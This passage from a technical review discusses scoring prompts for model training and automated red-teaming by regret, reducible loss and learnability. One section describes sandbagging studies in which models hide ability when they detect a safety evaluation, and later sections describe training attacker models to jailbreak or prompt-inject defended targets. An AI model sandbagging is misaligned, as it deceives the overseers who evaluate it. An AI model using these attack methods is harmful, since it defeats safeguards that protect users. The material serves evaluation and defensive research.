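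The estimate can also be too low if the training is too short or the examples are poor. If a developer tests many versions saved during training and keeps the highest score, as Taylor and colleagues did, chance will inflate the result, just as it inflates the best of several samples.

### Subtracting a reference model's loss

People who train models on messy data from the web face a similar problem. The examples with the highest loss might be the most instructive, or they might have the wrong label. Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, choose examples by their reducible loss:

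reducible loss = L(y | x, current model) − L(y | x, reference model).

Here x is the input, y is its label, and L is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to y. The reference model was trained on a separate holdout set that doesn't include the example. Its loss on the example approximates the irreducible loss, the part that would remain however much the current model learned from other data.

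Suppose, with invented numbers, that an example has the wrong label and both the current model and the reference model give that label a probability of 1%. Both losses are 4.6, so the reducible loss is zero. If the current model gives a correct label a probability of 10% and the reference model gives it 90%, the losses are 2.3 and 0.1, so the reducible loss is 2.2. If both models give a label 95%, the current model has already learned it and the reducible loss is zero again.

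The formula comes from trying to pick the example that would most improve the current model's predictions on the holdout set. Testing this directly would mean training on each candidate separately. But by Bayes' rule, learning an example would improve predictions of the holdout labels by as much as learning the holdout set would improve the prediction of that example's label. A developer can therefore train on the holdout set once and use the resulting model to score every candidate.

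Mindermann and colleagues took several shortcuts to reduce computation and measured how much each one changed the ranking of examples. A correlation of 1 would mean the same ranking as their most faithful version, which retrained five networks after every step. Using one network instead of five lowered the correlation to 0.75. Also keeping the reference model fixed while the current model learned lowered it to 0.63, and shrinking the reference model as well lowered it to 0.51.

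The version that needed less compute still worked well. The team gave random labels to 10% of the examples in CIFAR-100, a standard set of small images. A model trained on randomly chosen examples reached 50% accuracy, one trained on high-loss examples reached only 4%, and one trained on examples selected by reducible loss reached 60%. On a million clothing photographs from the web, the reference model was only 62% accurate, but the model trained with its help needed two passes through the data to match the best result that random selection achieved in 50.

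A weak reference model can be good enough because wrong labels are hard for any model to predict. Its losses are too high, so the reducible loss can be negative once the current model outperforms it. But ranking examples by reducible loss may still be useful.

*No Train No Gain* (2023) lists three steps in the method that add computation: training the reference model, running it once over all the data, and scoring extra candidates during training. In red-teaming, the reference model would have to keep running, because the attacker keeps writing new prompts.

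The estimate of achievable performance tends to be too low for unusual examples. A holdout set contains few similar cases, so the reference model does badly on them and their loss looks irreducible. The estimate improves as the holdout set grows, according to *Prioritizing Samples in Reinforcement Learning with Reducible Loss* (2022). Mindermann and colleagues consider it an advantage to pass over unusual examples, because these contribute little to average accuracy, but it is a serious drawback for a red team looking for rare failures. The formula also needs a correct answer to score. When a request has many good answers, the probability of one wording is a poor measure of how well a model would respond.

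A developer can also estimate the best achievable loss for a whole group of examples. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, give an example with two sources of numbers. One source always produces 0.1, and the other produces 0 or 1 with equal probability. A model has to make a single guess for both, either 0.3 or 0.6, and its loss is the squared error:

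| Guess | Loss on constant source | Loss on random source | Worst loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

Minimising the worst loss selects 0.6. Most of the loss on the random source is unavoidable, since even the ideal guess of 0.5 would lose 0.25. Subtracting the lower of the two losses in each column gives the regret, which excludes most of this unavoidable loss. Minimising the largest regret selects 0.3.

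The estimate is steadier for groups than for single examples, because chance errors tend to average out. Agarwal and Zhang prove that, under certain conditions, the extra worst-case regret from having only *n* examples shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*. But working with groups requires finding the best available model for each one.

They also show how a specialised reference can mislead. In a slightly simplified version of their example, three models have these losses:

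| Model | Loss on group 1 | Loss on group 2 | Worst loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Third | 0.51 | 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Minimax regret selects the second model, although the third is far better on group 2 and almost as good on group 1. Regret on group 1 is measured against the first model's perfect score. Neither of the other models comes near that score, so it exaggerates what an all-round model could achieve. Agarwal and Zhang suggest that this may happen in practice when the best model for a group has overfitted to it. Minimising the worst loss selects the third model, which they say is arguably the right choice.

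### Estimates from predicted scores

Many reinforcement-learning agents learn a value function V, which predicts how much reward the agent will collect from its current position. Comparing these predictions with the reward the agent actually collects gives an estimate of regret without a second agent.

Jiang and colleagues describe two such estimates. Positive value loss averages max(A, 0) over the steps of an attempt, where A is how much better the outcome was than V predicted. They warn that this estimate is highly biased because it depends on the agent's current policy, which may be poor. Maximum Monte Carlo, or MaxMC, reduces this bias by averaging R_max − V, where R_max is the highest score the agent has achieved on that level.

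Both become simple for a pass-or-fail prompt with a single response, if V correctly predicts the success rate *p*. A pass beats the prediction by 1 − *p* and happens with probability *p*, so positive value loss averages *p*(1 − *p*), the same as learnability. Once the target has passed at least once, MaxMC equals 1 − *p*, the ordinary loss. Before that, R_max is 0 and MaxMC is −*p*, which is zero if the target has no chance of passing. On the five example prompts from the start, this gives:

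| Prompt | True regret | Positive value loss | MaxMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: contradictory instructions | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: solvable, always failed | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| C: solvable, half failed | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| D: label is a coin flip | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| E: nearly mastered | 0.05 | 0.0475 | 0.05 |

Both estimates miss B, which has the highest regret, and reward D, which has none. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) warns more generally that poor estimates can cause the same two errors, leading the search to overlook informative tasks or to overemphasise tasks that the agent fails through randomness.

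In practice, value functions also have errors, which carry over into any estimate that uses V. *PACE* (2026) notes that Monte Carlo estimates, which use the scores of completed attempts, remove this bias but vary more and take more computation.

*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) introduces maximised negative advantage, an estimate that can detect a near miss. MaxMC needs at least one high score, which an agent is unlikely to get on the hardest levels. Maximised negative advantage instead uses the most promising position the agent reached. If V predicted a score of 0.8 from some point and the agent then failed, a score of 0.8 was apparently achievable.

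However, V may be too optimistic, which can make an impossible level seem full of near misses. Mead and colleagues therefore set the score to zero for any level that the agent has never solved. This removes impossible levels, but it also removes solvable ones that the agent has always failed, like prompt B.

Cho, Im and colleagues (2025), in *TRACED*, argue that positive value loss covers only one part of regret, the error in V. An agent may also choose badly because it doesn't know what its actions will do. They train a second network to predict what happens next, and estimate regret as

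positive value loss + α · average prediction error,

where α is a weight. In maze experiments, their full method took about 6% longer to train than ACCEL for the same number of updates and solved 22% more of the test mazes, in relative terms. Some of this gain may come from another addition, which favours levels that help the agent with other levels.

The prediction error can make the regret estimate too high where events are random, because those events stay unpredictable however well the agent acts. A single question and answer has no next state to predict, so adding the prediction error would make sense mainly for models that use tools or hold long conversations.

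### When the target underperforms on purpose

Estimates based on the target's own attempts are reliable only if the target is trying to do well. If it deliberately does worse than it can, which researchers call sandbagging, the estimate of U\* will be too low. Its failures will then seem to have little or no regret, and taking more samples may not help.

Researchers study hidden ability by training models to underperform in certain situations, so that they know how much better the models can do. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, built a coding model that normally passed about 65% of test cases but only about 20% when it saw signs of a safety evaluation. A developer who relied on its attempts during the evaluation could conclude that 20% was close to the model's limit and miss the 45-point gap.

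More reinforcement learning may not reveal the ability either, because it can't reward a good response that the model never gives. In Jang and colleagues' experiments, models trained only lightly to underperform recovered under reinforcement learning, but some trained more strongly did not.

Training the model on correct examples avoids this problem, because it no longer has to find good responses by itself. The coding model recovered its full ability after about 80 to 100 steps of training on good solutions written by a smaller model. The outside reference therefore doesn't have to be more capable than the target, as long as its examples are good. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) calls this kind of supervised training the most widely used way to bring out hidden ability.

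Taylor and colleagues found that training on one correct example of the task was enough to bring out the full performance of every underperforming model they built. Prompting was unreliable. Training on a different task worked for a model that underperformed broadly, but had almost no effect on one that underperformed on a single kind of task, so the example has to come from the task being tested.

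Detecting the underperformance was much harder than removing it. Even when the evaluators could use training, they judged only two out of five models correctly, partly because honest models improved too. Telling the two kinds of model apart matters less for regret, which counts avoidable failures whether or not they were deliberate. But training can still improve a model by more than it was underperforming. One model gained about 35 points after training on a single example, although it had been hiding only about 13.

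In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) elicit hidden capabilities without training the target model. They compare the model's internal activity when it performs honestly and when it underperforms, then adjust a small part of that activity to match the honest case. Across eleven models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, this recovered between 94% and 101% of the hidden performance, about as much as fine-tuning. The method requires a few examples of the model performing honestly, which a developer may not have, and it failed on a model protected by the circuit-breaker defence.

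When neither training nor internal access is possible, a trusted model can provide a lower bound. AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* suggests sampling such a model many times and treating its best results as the least the target should be able to find with more training. For self-play, it suggests freezing one player and continuing to train the other against it. If the frozen player's reward barely falls, that is some evidence that it had not been holding back.

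None of these methods can show that a model couldn't do better. Taylor and colleagues caution that models trained to underperform may be easier to restore to full performance than models that underperform for reasons of their own. The models they tested had a password that restored normal performance, so the team could check how much ability each one was hiding. Without such a check, a developer whose attempts to improve performance all fail can't tell whether the ability is missing or still hidden.

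## Learnability: preferring prompts the model sometimes gets right

Learnability, *p*(1 − *p*), can be calculated without estimating achievable performance. Researchers mostly use it to choose training data for models that learn by trial and error, because they learn most easily from prompts they already sometimes get right.

### Two ways to derive the formula

The first derivation is purely statistical. If a pass scores 1 and a fail scores 0, the average score is *p*. A pass is 1 − *p* above the average and happens with probability *p*, while a fail is *p* below it and happens with probability 1 − *p*. The variance is the average squared distance from the average:

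*p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*² = *p*(1 − *p*).

Tzannetos, Gomes Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Proximal Curriculum for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, reach the same formula by asking how much an agent learns from one attempt. In the simplest case they analyse, each task offers two actions. One reaches the goal with probability *p*\*, and the other never does. The agent picks the useful action with probability *q*, so its success rate is *p* = *q* · *p*\*. It learns by REINFORCE without subtracting an average score, so a failure, which scores 0, changes nothing. A success moves the agent towards the ideal policy by 2η(1 − *q*), where η is the learning rate. The step shrinks as *q* approaches 1 because there is less left to correct. The expected progress is the chance of a success times the size of the step:

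2η*p*(1 − *q*) = 2η*p*(1 − *p*/*p*\*).

If *p*\* is 1, this is learnability multiplied by a constant. The agent has few successes to learn from on tasks it nearly always fails, and little room to improve on tasks it nearly always passes.

Tzannetos and colleagues propose the selection rule *p*(*p*\* − *p*), the success rate times the regret. It would give the coin-flip prompt a score of zero, because nobody can beat 50% on it. But *p*\* is usually unknown, so their experiments set it to 1 for every task, which reduces the rule to *p*(1 − *p*). They acknowledge that this could lead to poor choices, for example when even the best policy succeeds less than half the time.

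They also tested each factor alone. In one environment, the agent steered an object through a gate to a goal. In the other, it had to turn one grid pattern into another. The table shows average success after a million training steps:

| How the next task was chosen | Gate | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| Favouring high *p*(1 − *p*) | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| At random | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Favouring high *p* | 0.50 | 0.11 |
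| Favouring high 1 − *p* | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The method in the last row amounts to favouring high loss, and the agent learned almost nothing from it. The first row makes its method look slightly better than it is, because measuring *p* took many extra attempts. A version that used the agent's own value predictions needed no extra attempts and scored 0.71 in both environments.

### Why identical results teach nothing

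Language models often learn to reason through methods that compare several responses to the same prompt. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is one of the most common. Basic GRPO gives each response an advantage, which is its score minus the group's average score. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose the target passes two of eight attempts. The average is 0.25, so each pass has an advantage of 0.75 and each fail has an advantage of −0.25. The average squared advantage is 0.1875, which equals the group's learnability, 0.25 × 0.75. If all eight attempts pass, or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update.

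Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, trained models only on prompts with a measured success rate in a middle band, such as 0.2 to 0.8. This raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks by 4.2 points for a 3-billion-parameter model and 4.5 points for a 7-billion-parameter model. Removing only the prompts that the smaller model always failed did not help.

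### LILO

Foster, Sims and colleagues (2025), in *LILO*, connect learnability to the improvement that a single update can produce. For a small update, the gain in the model's average score *J* is roughly η‖∇*J*‖², where ∇*J* is the gradient of *J*. Their theorem limits how large that gradient can be:

‖∇*J*‖² ≤ *S* · *p*(1 − *p*),

where *S* measures how sensitive the probability of a typical response is to the model's weights. The proof assumes that the reward arrives only at the end of a response. It also assumes that the way the gradients of different tokens line up is uncorrelated with the advantages of those tokens. For learnability to determine the ranking of prompts, *S* must also not fall as learnability rises, and the team found almost no correlation between the two.

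The theorem gives an upper bound on improvement, so a prompt with zero learnability can't help, and even one with high learnability may help very little. Foster and colleagues conclude that prioritising learnability maximises expected improvement, but an upper bound can't establish that. Their measurements partly support the conclusion, with correlations between learnability and the squared gradient ranging from 0.13 to 0.71, depending on the training method and the dataset.

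Standard GRPO is an exception because it divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores. The average squared advantage is then 1 for every *p* strictly between 0 and 1, so the ceiling no longer depends on learnability. *Actor-Curator* (2026) instead uses the average absolute advantage, which is 2√(*p*(1 − *p*)) and still peaks at one half. Both results are correct, and they differ because squaring gives more weight to large advantages. When successes are rare, a few responses have very large advantages and the rest have small ones. The case for prompts near one half is therefore weaker under standard GRPO, though prompts at exactly 0 or 1 remain useless.

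The selection algorithm is simple:

1. Draw a pool of questions four times as large as the training batch.
2. Let the model attempt each question eight times.
3. Calculate each question's measured success rate *p̂* and its learnability, *p̂*(1 − *p̂*).
4. Train on the quarter of the pool with the highest learnability, then draw a new pool.

Foster and colleagues added LILO to three training methods, using mathematics questions and models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. PPO predicts scores with a learned value function, while VinePPO estimates them from extra attempts. The speed-up is the reduction in training steps needed to match the best accuracy reached without LILO.

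| Training method | Questions | Speed-up in steps | Final test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | MATH (competition) | 2.5× | 19.1% → 21.8% |
| PPO | GSM8K (primary school) | 1.9× | 51.1% → 53.2% |
| VinePPO | MATH | 3.2× | 22.8% → 24.9% |
| VinePPO | GSM8K | 3.3× | 53.2% → 55.9% |
| GRPO | ORZ57K (mixed) | 1.5× | 35.5% → 37.1% |

Each step takes longer because the model attempts questions that are then discarded. A PPO step went from 220 to 280 seconds, so cutting the number of steps 2.5-fold cuts training time roughly in half. VinePPO already makes hundreds of attempts per question, so its steps took only 2.5% longer.

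Learnability estimates also go out of date quickly. When the team kept a list of learnable questions and refreshed it every 5, 10 or 50 steps, the model overfitted to those questions. As the model neared 95% accuracy on its GSM8K training questions, the team struggled to find learnable ones until they doubled the pool. In another test, they started with a model that had already been through extensive reinforcement learning. Plenty of questions were still highly learnable for this model, but training on them barely improved its accuracy.

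### How little eight attempts reveal

The algorithm ranks questions by their measured success rate, but eight attempts give a poor estimate of the true rate. If the true rate is 50%, the measured rate has a standard deviation of 18 percentage points. If the model passes four attempts out of eight, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 16% to 84%.

*Goldilocks RL* (2026) gives the chance that *G* attempts all have the same result:

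*p*ᴳ + (1 − *p*)ᴳ.

For eight attempts, the chances are:

| True success rate | All eight results the same | Three to five passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8% | 71% |
| 0.2 | 17% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 43% | 4% |
| 0.01 | 92% | under 0.1% |

If each test consists of eight attempts, a prompt that the target passes one time in ten will look impossible in 43% of tests. Selecting the highest-scoring prompts adds another error. Suppose a pool contains 900 prompts with a true pass rate of 0.2 and 100 with a true pass rate of 0.5. About 41 of the first group and 27 of the second will get exactly four passes, so most of the prompts that appear to have a pass rate of 0.5 are ones the target usually fails.

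More attempts reduce the error but take more compute. Foster and colleagues also tried making two attempts at every question and using the remaining attempts on those that looked learnable. They found batches almost as learnable, by the same noisy measure, with a quarter of the attempts.

Another option is to train a model to predict success from the wording of the question, but the prediction can hide the quantity that matters. If the prompts that look alike to the predictor have an average success rate μ, and their true rates vary around it with variance τ², their average learnability is

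μ(1 − μ) − τ².

If the target always passes half of the prompts and always fails the other half, the mean success rate μ is 0.5 and the variance between prompts τ² is 0.25, so the learnability is zero. *Goldilocks RL* therefore trains its predictor on how much the results of repeated attempts at a prompt vary, instead of on the success rate.

### Rewarding a model for writing learnable questions

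LILO selects from questions that people have written, while other systems train a model to write new ones. The question-writer corresponds to the attacker in red-teaming, and the model that answers, called the solver, corresponds to the target.

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) use one language model in both roles. It writes small programming problems, such as predicting a program's output, and running the code provides the correct answer. If *p̂* is the solver's measured success rate, the question-writer's reward is

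- 0 if *p̂* is 0 or 1,
- 1 − *p̂* otherwise.

Zhao and colleagues describe this as favouring moderate difficulty, but the highest reward goes to a question that the solver gets right only once. With *n* attempts, the expected reward at a true success rate *p* is

(1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*)ⁿ,

which for eight attempts peaks at about *p* = 0.26. The reward resembles loss with the always-failed questions removed. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) finds a similar peak, near 0.2, for its own reward with eight attempts.

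Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, use a reward that does peak at one half:

1 − 2|*p̂* − ½|.

Here the solver answers each mathematics question ten times, and *p̂* is the share of answers that match the most common one, so it measures agreement rather than correctness. The system keeps questions with three to seven matching answers and trains the solver to give the most common answer, whether or not it is right.

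Questions from a trained question-writer raised the average mathematics score of a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters from 42.6 to 49.9. Questions from an untrained question-writer raised it to 45.0, so the training accounted for roughly two thirds of the gain. The most common answer to each question served as its label. As the questions became harder, the accuracy of these labels fell from 79% to 63% over three rounds, according to GPT-4o, and the solver's performance dropped sharply in the fourth. Wrong labels don't fully explain the decline, because a smaller model started getting worse while about 70% of its labels were still correct.

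To justify the peak at one half, Huang and colleagues cite the theory of Bae and colleagues. It concerns training with a penalty of weight β for drifting from the starting policy. The distance between the starting policy and the ideal one is exactly

log(1 − *p* + *p*e^(1/β)) − *p*/β.

Bae and colleagues claim that this distance is never less than *p*(1 − *p*)/(2β²), which is highest at *p* = 0.5. The expression is a good approximation when β is large, but it isn't a valid lower bound when β is small. With β = 0.1 and *p* = 0.5, it gives 12.5, while the exact distance is only 4.3 and rises to 6.7 at *p* = 0.1. R-Zero used a penalty weight of 0.01, so this argument does little to support its preference for one half.

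### A fixable failure scores zero and a coin flip scores the maximum

Learnability goes wrong on two of the five example prompts. It gives zero to prompt B, the fixable failure that happens every time, and the maximum to prompt D, the coin flip. In the theory of Bae and colleagues, the starting policy is "already optimal" on a prompt like B. If every response the target might give scores 0, making some of them more likely can't raise the average. But a good response may still exist that the target never gives.

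Learnability is the same at *p* = 0.1 and *p* = 0.9, although the target fails nine times as often at *p* = 0.1.

Foster and colleagues acknowledge the coin-flip problem with almost the same example. A trained question-writer can make the problem worse, because it can produce more such prompts. If the solver can only guess among four options, its success rate stays at 0.25 however long it trains, and the question continues to earn almost the highest expected reward under *Absolute Zero*'s scheme. R-Zero gives the maximum reward to an ambiguous question if half of the solver's answers follow one reading and half follow another. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* argues that a sufficiently capable question-writer can maximise its reward in several ways that teach the solver nothing useful.

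### Measuring progress directly

One reply is to base the reward on learning progress, which *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026) describes as the rate at which performance on a task changes during training. On new coin-flip prompts, the success rate is 50% before and after training, so the progress is zero.

Small changes are hard to measure. If the model gets a prompt right half the time, and we sample eight attempts before training and eight after, the standard deviation of the measured change is 25 percentage points, so apparent gains of that size will be common. Reducing the standard deviation to 2.5 points would take 800 attempts before and 800 after. Averaging over many prompts reduces the noise but doesn't give a score for each prompt.

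In *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to problems like prompt B. They collected mathematics problems that a Llama model with 3 billion parameters had failed to solve in any of 128 attempts. A second copy of the model wrote easier practice questions. They trained the solver briefly on each set of questions, tested it on some of the hard problems, and used the change in the solver's score as the question-writer's reward.

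Adding the most effective practice questions to the training data raised the share of hard test problems solved at least once in 32 attempts by 9.3 percentage points on one dataset and 4.2 on another, compared with training on the hard problems alone. Question-writers rewarded for learnability did worse. They lost about 70% of the original model's variety, and some of the solvers trained on their questions collapsed. Yet 55% of their questions had correct answers, compared with 33% of the most effective practice questions.

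Before this training, the solver could already solve about 8% of the hard test problems within 32 new attempts. So the experiment shows that practice on easier questions can make very rare successes more common, but it is weaker evidence about prompts on which the true success rate is zero.

The method is expensive because every reward requires a training run. *CompassPlay* (2026) uses a cheaper approximation. It calculates the gradient *g* of the solver's loss on a correct solution to the new question, and the gradient *g*_ref of its loss on a set of reference problems. A small training step on the new question reduces the reference loss in proportion to the inner product of the two gradients. The question-writer's reward is their cosine,

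*g* · *g*_ref / (‖*g*‖ ‖*g*_ref‖),

which measures whether the gradients point the same way and ignores their size. Otherwise, a question could score highly just by having a large gradient.

The researchers compared this reward with *Absolute Zero*'s in three runs of each, using a model with 7 billion parameters:

| Question-writer's reward | Coding accuracy | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
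| None (one run) | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| *Absolute Zero* | 56.9% | 47.7% |
| *CompassPlay* | 58.4% | 50.4% |

The gain is 1.5 points on coding and 2.7 points on mathematics, but the mathematics gain is less certain because the *CompassPlay* runs varied by about as much. *Absolute Zero*'s reward did no better on mathematics than giving the question-writer no reward. A *CompassPlay* run used 95 GPU-hours, compared with 109 for the team's own version of the Sundaram method, which was less accurate.

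The question-writer can exploit the new reward by copying the theorem that supplies the reference gradient. In a theorem-proving experiment where it could see that theorem, 96% of its eligible questions were near-copies by the 75th round. Multiplying the reward by a measure of novelty suppressed the copying. *CompassPlay* still rewards a prompt only if the solver passes some attempts and fails others, so prompt B gets no reward.

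Forecasts can partly replace measurements of an agent's progress. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel, 2026) combines measured progress with a language model's predictions of which tasks the agent can learn now and which would help it with others. Across 256 goals in a survival game, the benefit ranged from slightly faster learning to larger gains that lasted until the end of training, depending on how the agent transferred skills between tasks.

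### Producing a first success

Another reply is to help the target until it has some success to learn from. *From Reasoning Chains to Verifiable Subproblems* (2026) splits a hard problem into smaller ones with checkable answers and gives credit for each one solved before the first mistake. If an attempt gets the first, second and fourth of four parts right, it earns credit for two. Attempts that all fail the full problem can then score differently, so the target gets an update. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) instead gives partial credit by comparing an attempt with a reference solution.

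Both methods need more information about the task than a final verdict. The developer can also train the target directly on a good response, as in the experiments that recovered hidden abilities. This is easy for many harmful requests, because a simple refusal is a good response. Prompt B may then be excellent training data even though its learnability is zero.

### Judging the same response again

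If a model judges the responses, some of the variation in their scores comes from the judge. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) describes the variance of the scores as a signal of learnability, but warns that surface features such as length can sway reward models. If a judge randomly passes half of a set of equally good responses, the prompt appears to have the highest possible learnability.

Judging every response twice can expose this. If the two verdicts are independent apart from the quality of the response, their covariance measures the variation that comes from the responses. It averages zero for the random judge and is about 0.25 for a consistent judge that passes half of the responses. This requires an extra verdict per response but no new responses from the target.

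As with regret, a second verdict can't reveal a consistent bias. It also doesn't help with prompt D if the judge checks each answer against the same stored label. The developer can find out that the label is arbitrary only by asking other people to label the prompt independently and seeing whether they agree.

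## When the attacker itself has nothing to learn from

"Learnable" can mean learnable by the target or by the attacker. The target can learn from a prompt if training on it would improve its responses. The attacker can learn from a set of attempts if some of its prompts work better than others and the results show which.

The attacker can have something to learn even when its prompts have zero learnability for the target, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose the target always fails half of the attacker's prompts and always passes the rest. Each prompt has a learnability of zero for the target, but the attacker can learn to write only prompts that the target fails. Now suppose the target fails every prompt half the time, whatever the wording. Each prompt has the highest possible learnability for the target, 0.25, but the attacker has nothing to learn because no prompt is better than another.

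Let *s* be the attacker's success rate. Rearranging the earlier formula for average learnability divides the variance of the attacker's results into two parts:

*s*(1 − *s*) = average of *p*(1 − *p*) + variance of *p*,

where the average and the variance on the right run over the prompts that the attacker writes, and *p* is the target's success rate on each. Only the variance of *p* reflects differences between prompts, so only that part can teach the attacker anything. In the first example it accounts for all of the 0.25, and in the second for none of it. If the target passes nearly every attempt, *s* is close to zero and both parts almost vanish.

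### The chance of a mixed group

Many attackers train with GRPO or a similar method, which compares several prompts the attacker wrote for the same goal. Like the target, the attacker learns nothing from a group in which every prompt gets the same result, so a useful group has at least one success and one failure.

For *K* independent attempts at a goal, the chance of a mixed group is 1 minus the chances that all of them fail or all succeed:

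1 − (1 − *s*)ᴷ − *s*ᴷ.

With eight attempts per group, this gives:

| Attacker's success rate | Chance of a mixed group | Groups needed per mixed group, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.08% | 1,250 |
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 125 |
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 13 |
| 0.2 | 83% | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 99% | 1.0 |

*DRIFT* (2026) derives the same formula for models that are learning to reason. It classes a problem as medium difficulty if at least 80% of its groups are mixed, which with eight attempts per group requires a success rate between about 18% and 82%. An attacker facing a very robust target starts with a success rate far below that range.

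Larger groups don't solve the problem. When *s* is small, the chance of a mixed group is roughly *Ks*, so doubling the group size doubles both that chance and the number of attempts per group. The attacker still gets about one mixed group for every 1/*s* attempts.

The average success rate can also overstate how much the attacker has to learn from. If the attacker succeeds 1% of the time on every goal, 7.7% of its groups are mixed. If it succeeds half the time on 2% of goals and never on the others, its average is still 1%, but only 2% of its groups are mixed, all on the easy goals.

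With pass-or-fail scoring, replacing loss with regret doesn't help an attacker that finds no failures. A prompt that the target always passes has zero loss and zero regret, so every prompt the attacker tries earns the same reward under either objective.

### Rare successes

In *PISmith*, Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker against Meta-SecAlign-8B, a model trained to resist prompt injection. With standard GRPO, the attacker succeeded on an average of only 5% of attempts across 13 benchmarks.

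The team identified two causes. The attacker copied its few early successes too closely and stopped trying anything else. Even when it kept exploring, the many failures in each group outweighed the rare success in the training update.

Their remedy adds two things to the training signal while rewards are low: a bonus for randomness, which keeps the attacker's prompts varied, and a multiplier, which gives each success more weight. Both shrink as the attacker improves. Together they raised the success rate to 87%. The bonus alone reached 57%. The multiplier alone reached 9%, presumably because there were too few successes to multiply.

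Discarding prompts whose attempts all get the same result is a remedy used in training target models, but it doesn't carry over to training attackers. The difficulty of an attacker's task depends mainly on the target, and Yin, Geng and colleagues point out that against a strong defence, discarding the groups in which every attack fails would leave almost no data.

The bonus and the multiplier also work only if the attacker sometimes succeeds. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, studied a graph-search task that a language model never solved before training. Methods that gave more frequent rewards, encouraged variety or assigned credit more precisely all failed to get training started. Adding easier examples worked, without changing the learning algorithm. For an attacker, an easier example can be the same goal with a less robust target.

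### Partial credit from a weakened copy

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *AUTO-RT*, made a copy of the target and partly undid its safety training. The attacker sends each prompt to both models and earns

- 0 if the copy responds safely,
- 1 if the copy responds harmfully but the target responds safely,
- 2 if both respond harmfully.

The scheme relies on the team's observation that prompts which fail against the copy usually fail against the target too. A prompt that worked only on the target would get no reward.

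Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of prompts work on the target and 20% work on the copy, including all those that work on the target. Using the copy then raises the share of groups of eight prompts that contain different rewards from 7.7% to 83%.

But partial credit can change which prompt is best for the attacker. A prompt that always works on the copy and never on the target earns 1 every time. A prompt that works on both models 40% of the time and on neither the rest of the time earns 0.8 on average. The attacker therefore earns more from the first prompt, although only the second ever exposes a failure in the target.

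A copy too similar to the target gives hardly any extra rewards, while one that is too weak may reward prompts that don't work against the target. Liu, Zhou and colleagues made progressively weaker copies and looked for reversals, where a prompt worked on one copy but failed on a weaker one. A sudden rise in reversals suggests that the weakening has damaged the model more generally. Using the last copy before the rise gave the best results on the six targets they examined.

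The table shows the average success rate of each attacker's 100 best strategies on harmful requests held back from training. The full method also stops an attempt early if it repeats old strategies or drifts from the original request.

| Target | Standard reinforcement learning | With partial credit | With partial credit and early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 2.1% | 6.8% | 11.0% |
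| Gemma 2 2B | 6.2% | 25.3% | 48.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.6% | 14.6% | 15.0% |

Partial credit seems to have helped a great deal on some targets and not at all on others. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the full method raised the success rate from 0.5% to 13.5%. On Gemma 2 9B, it did no better than standard training, which already succeeded about 45% of the time.

### Targets in order of strength

An attacker can also train against weaker targets first, instead of dividing its effort between a copy and the real target. *Jailbreak-R1* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) used three weakened copies, starting with the weakest. At each stage, the attacker earned a reward only for succeeding against the current copy, plus a bonus for variety. Its rewards rose steadily, but not when it trained against the original model instead, where successes were sparse.

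Someone testing another company's model usually can't weaken it, but can practise on other models. In *Climbing the Hill* (September 2026), Yin, Jin and colleagues did this with a 4-billion-parameter attacker and two recent OpenAI models, GPT-5.6-Luna and the more robust GPT-5.6-Terra. They trained the attacker with the *PISmith* method throughout and changed only the target. The tests came from AgentDyn, a set of 560 prompt-injection scenarios, about a third of which the attacker had trained on.

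| Targets used in training | Target tested | Success per attempt | Success within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | Luna | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Luna | Luna | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna | Luna | 66.3% | 87.5% |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna, Terra | Luna | 69.6% | 93.8% |
| Terra | Terra | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5-nano, Terra | Terra | 0.9% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna, Terra | Terra | 18.3% | 45.0% |

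Starting with an easy target did not always work. The attacker learned to beat GPT-4o-mini, but Luna blocked nearly all of those attacks, so the attacker got almost no reward at the start of the second stage. Training against an undefended model and the frontier model together also ended at 0%.

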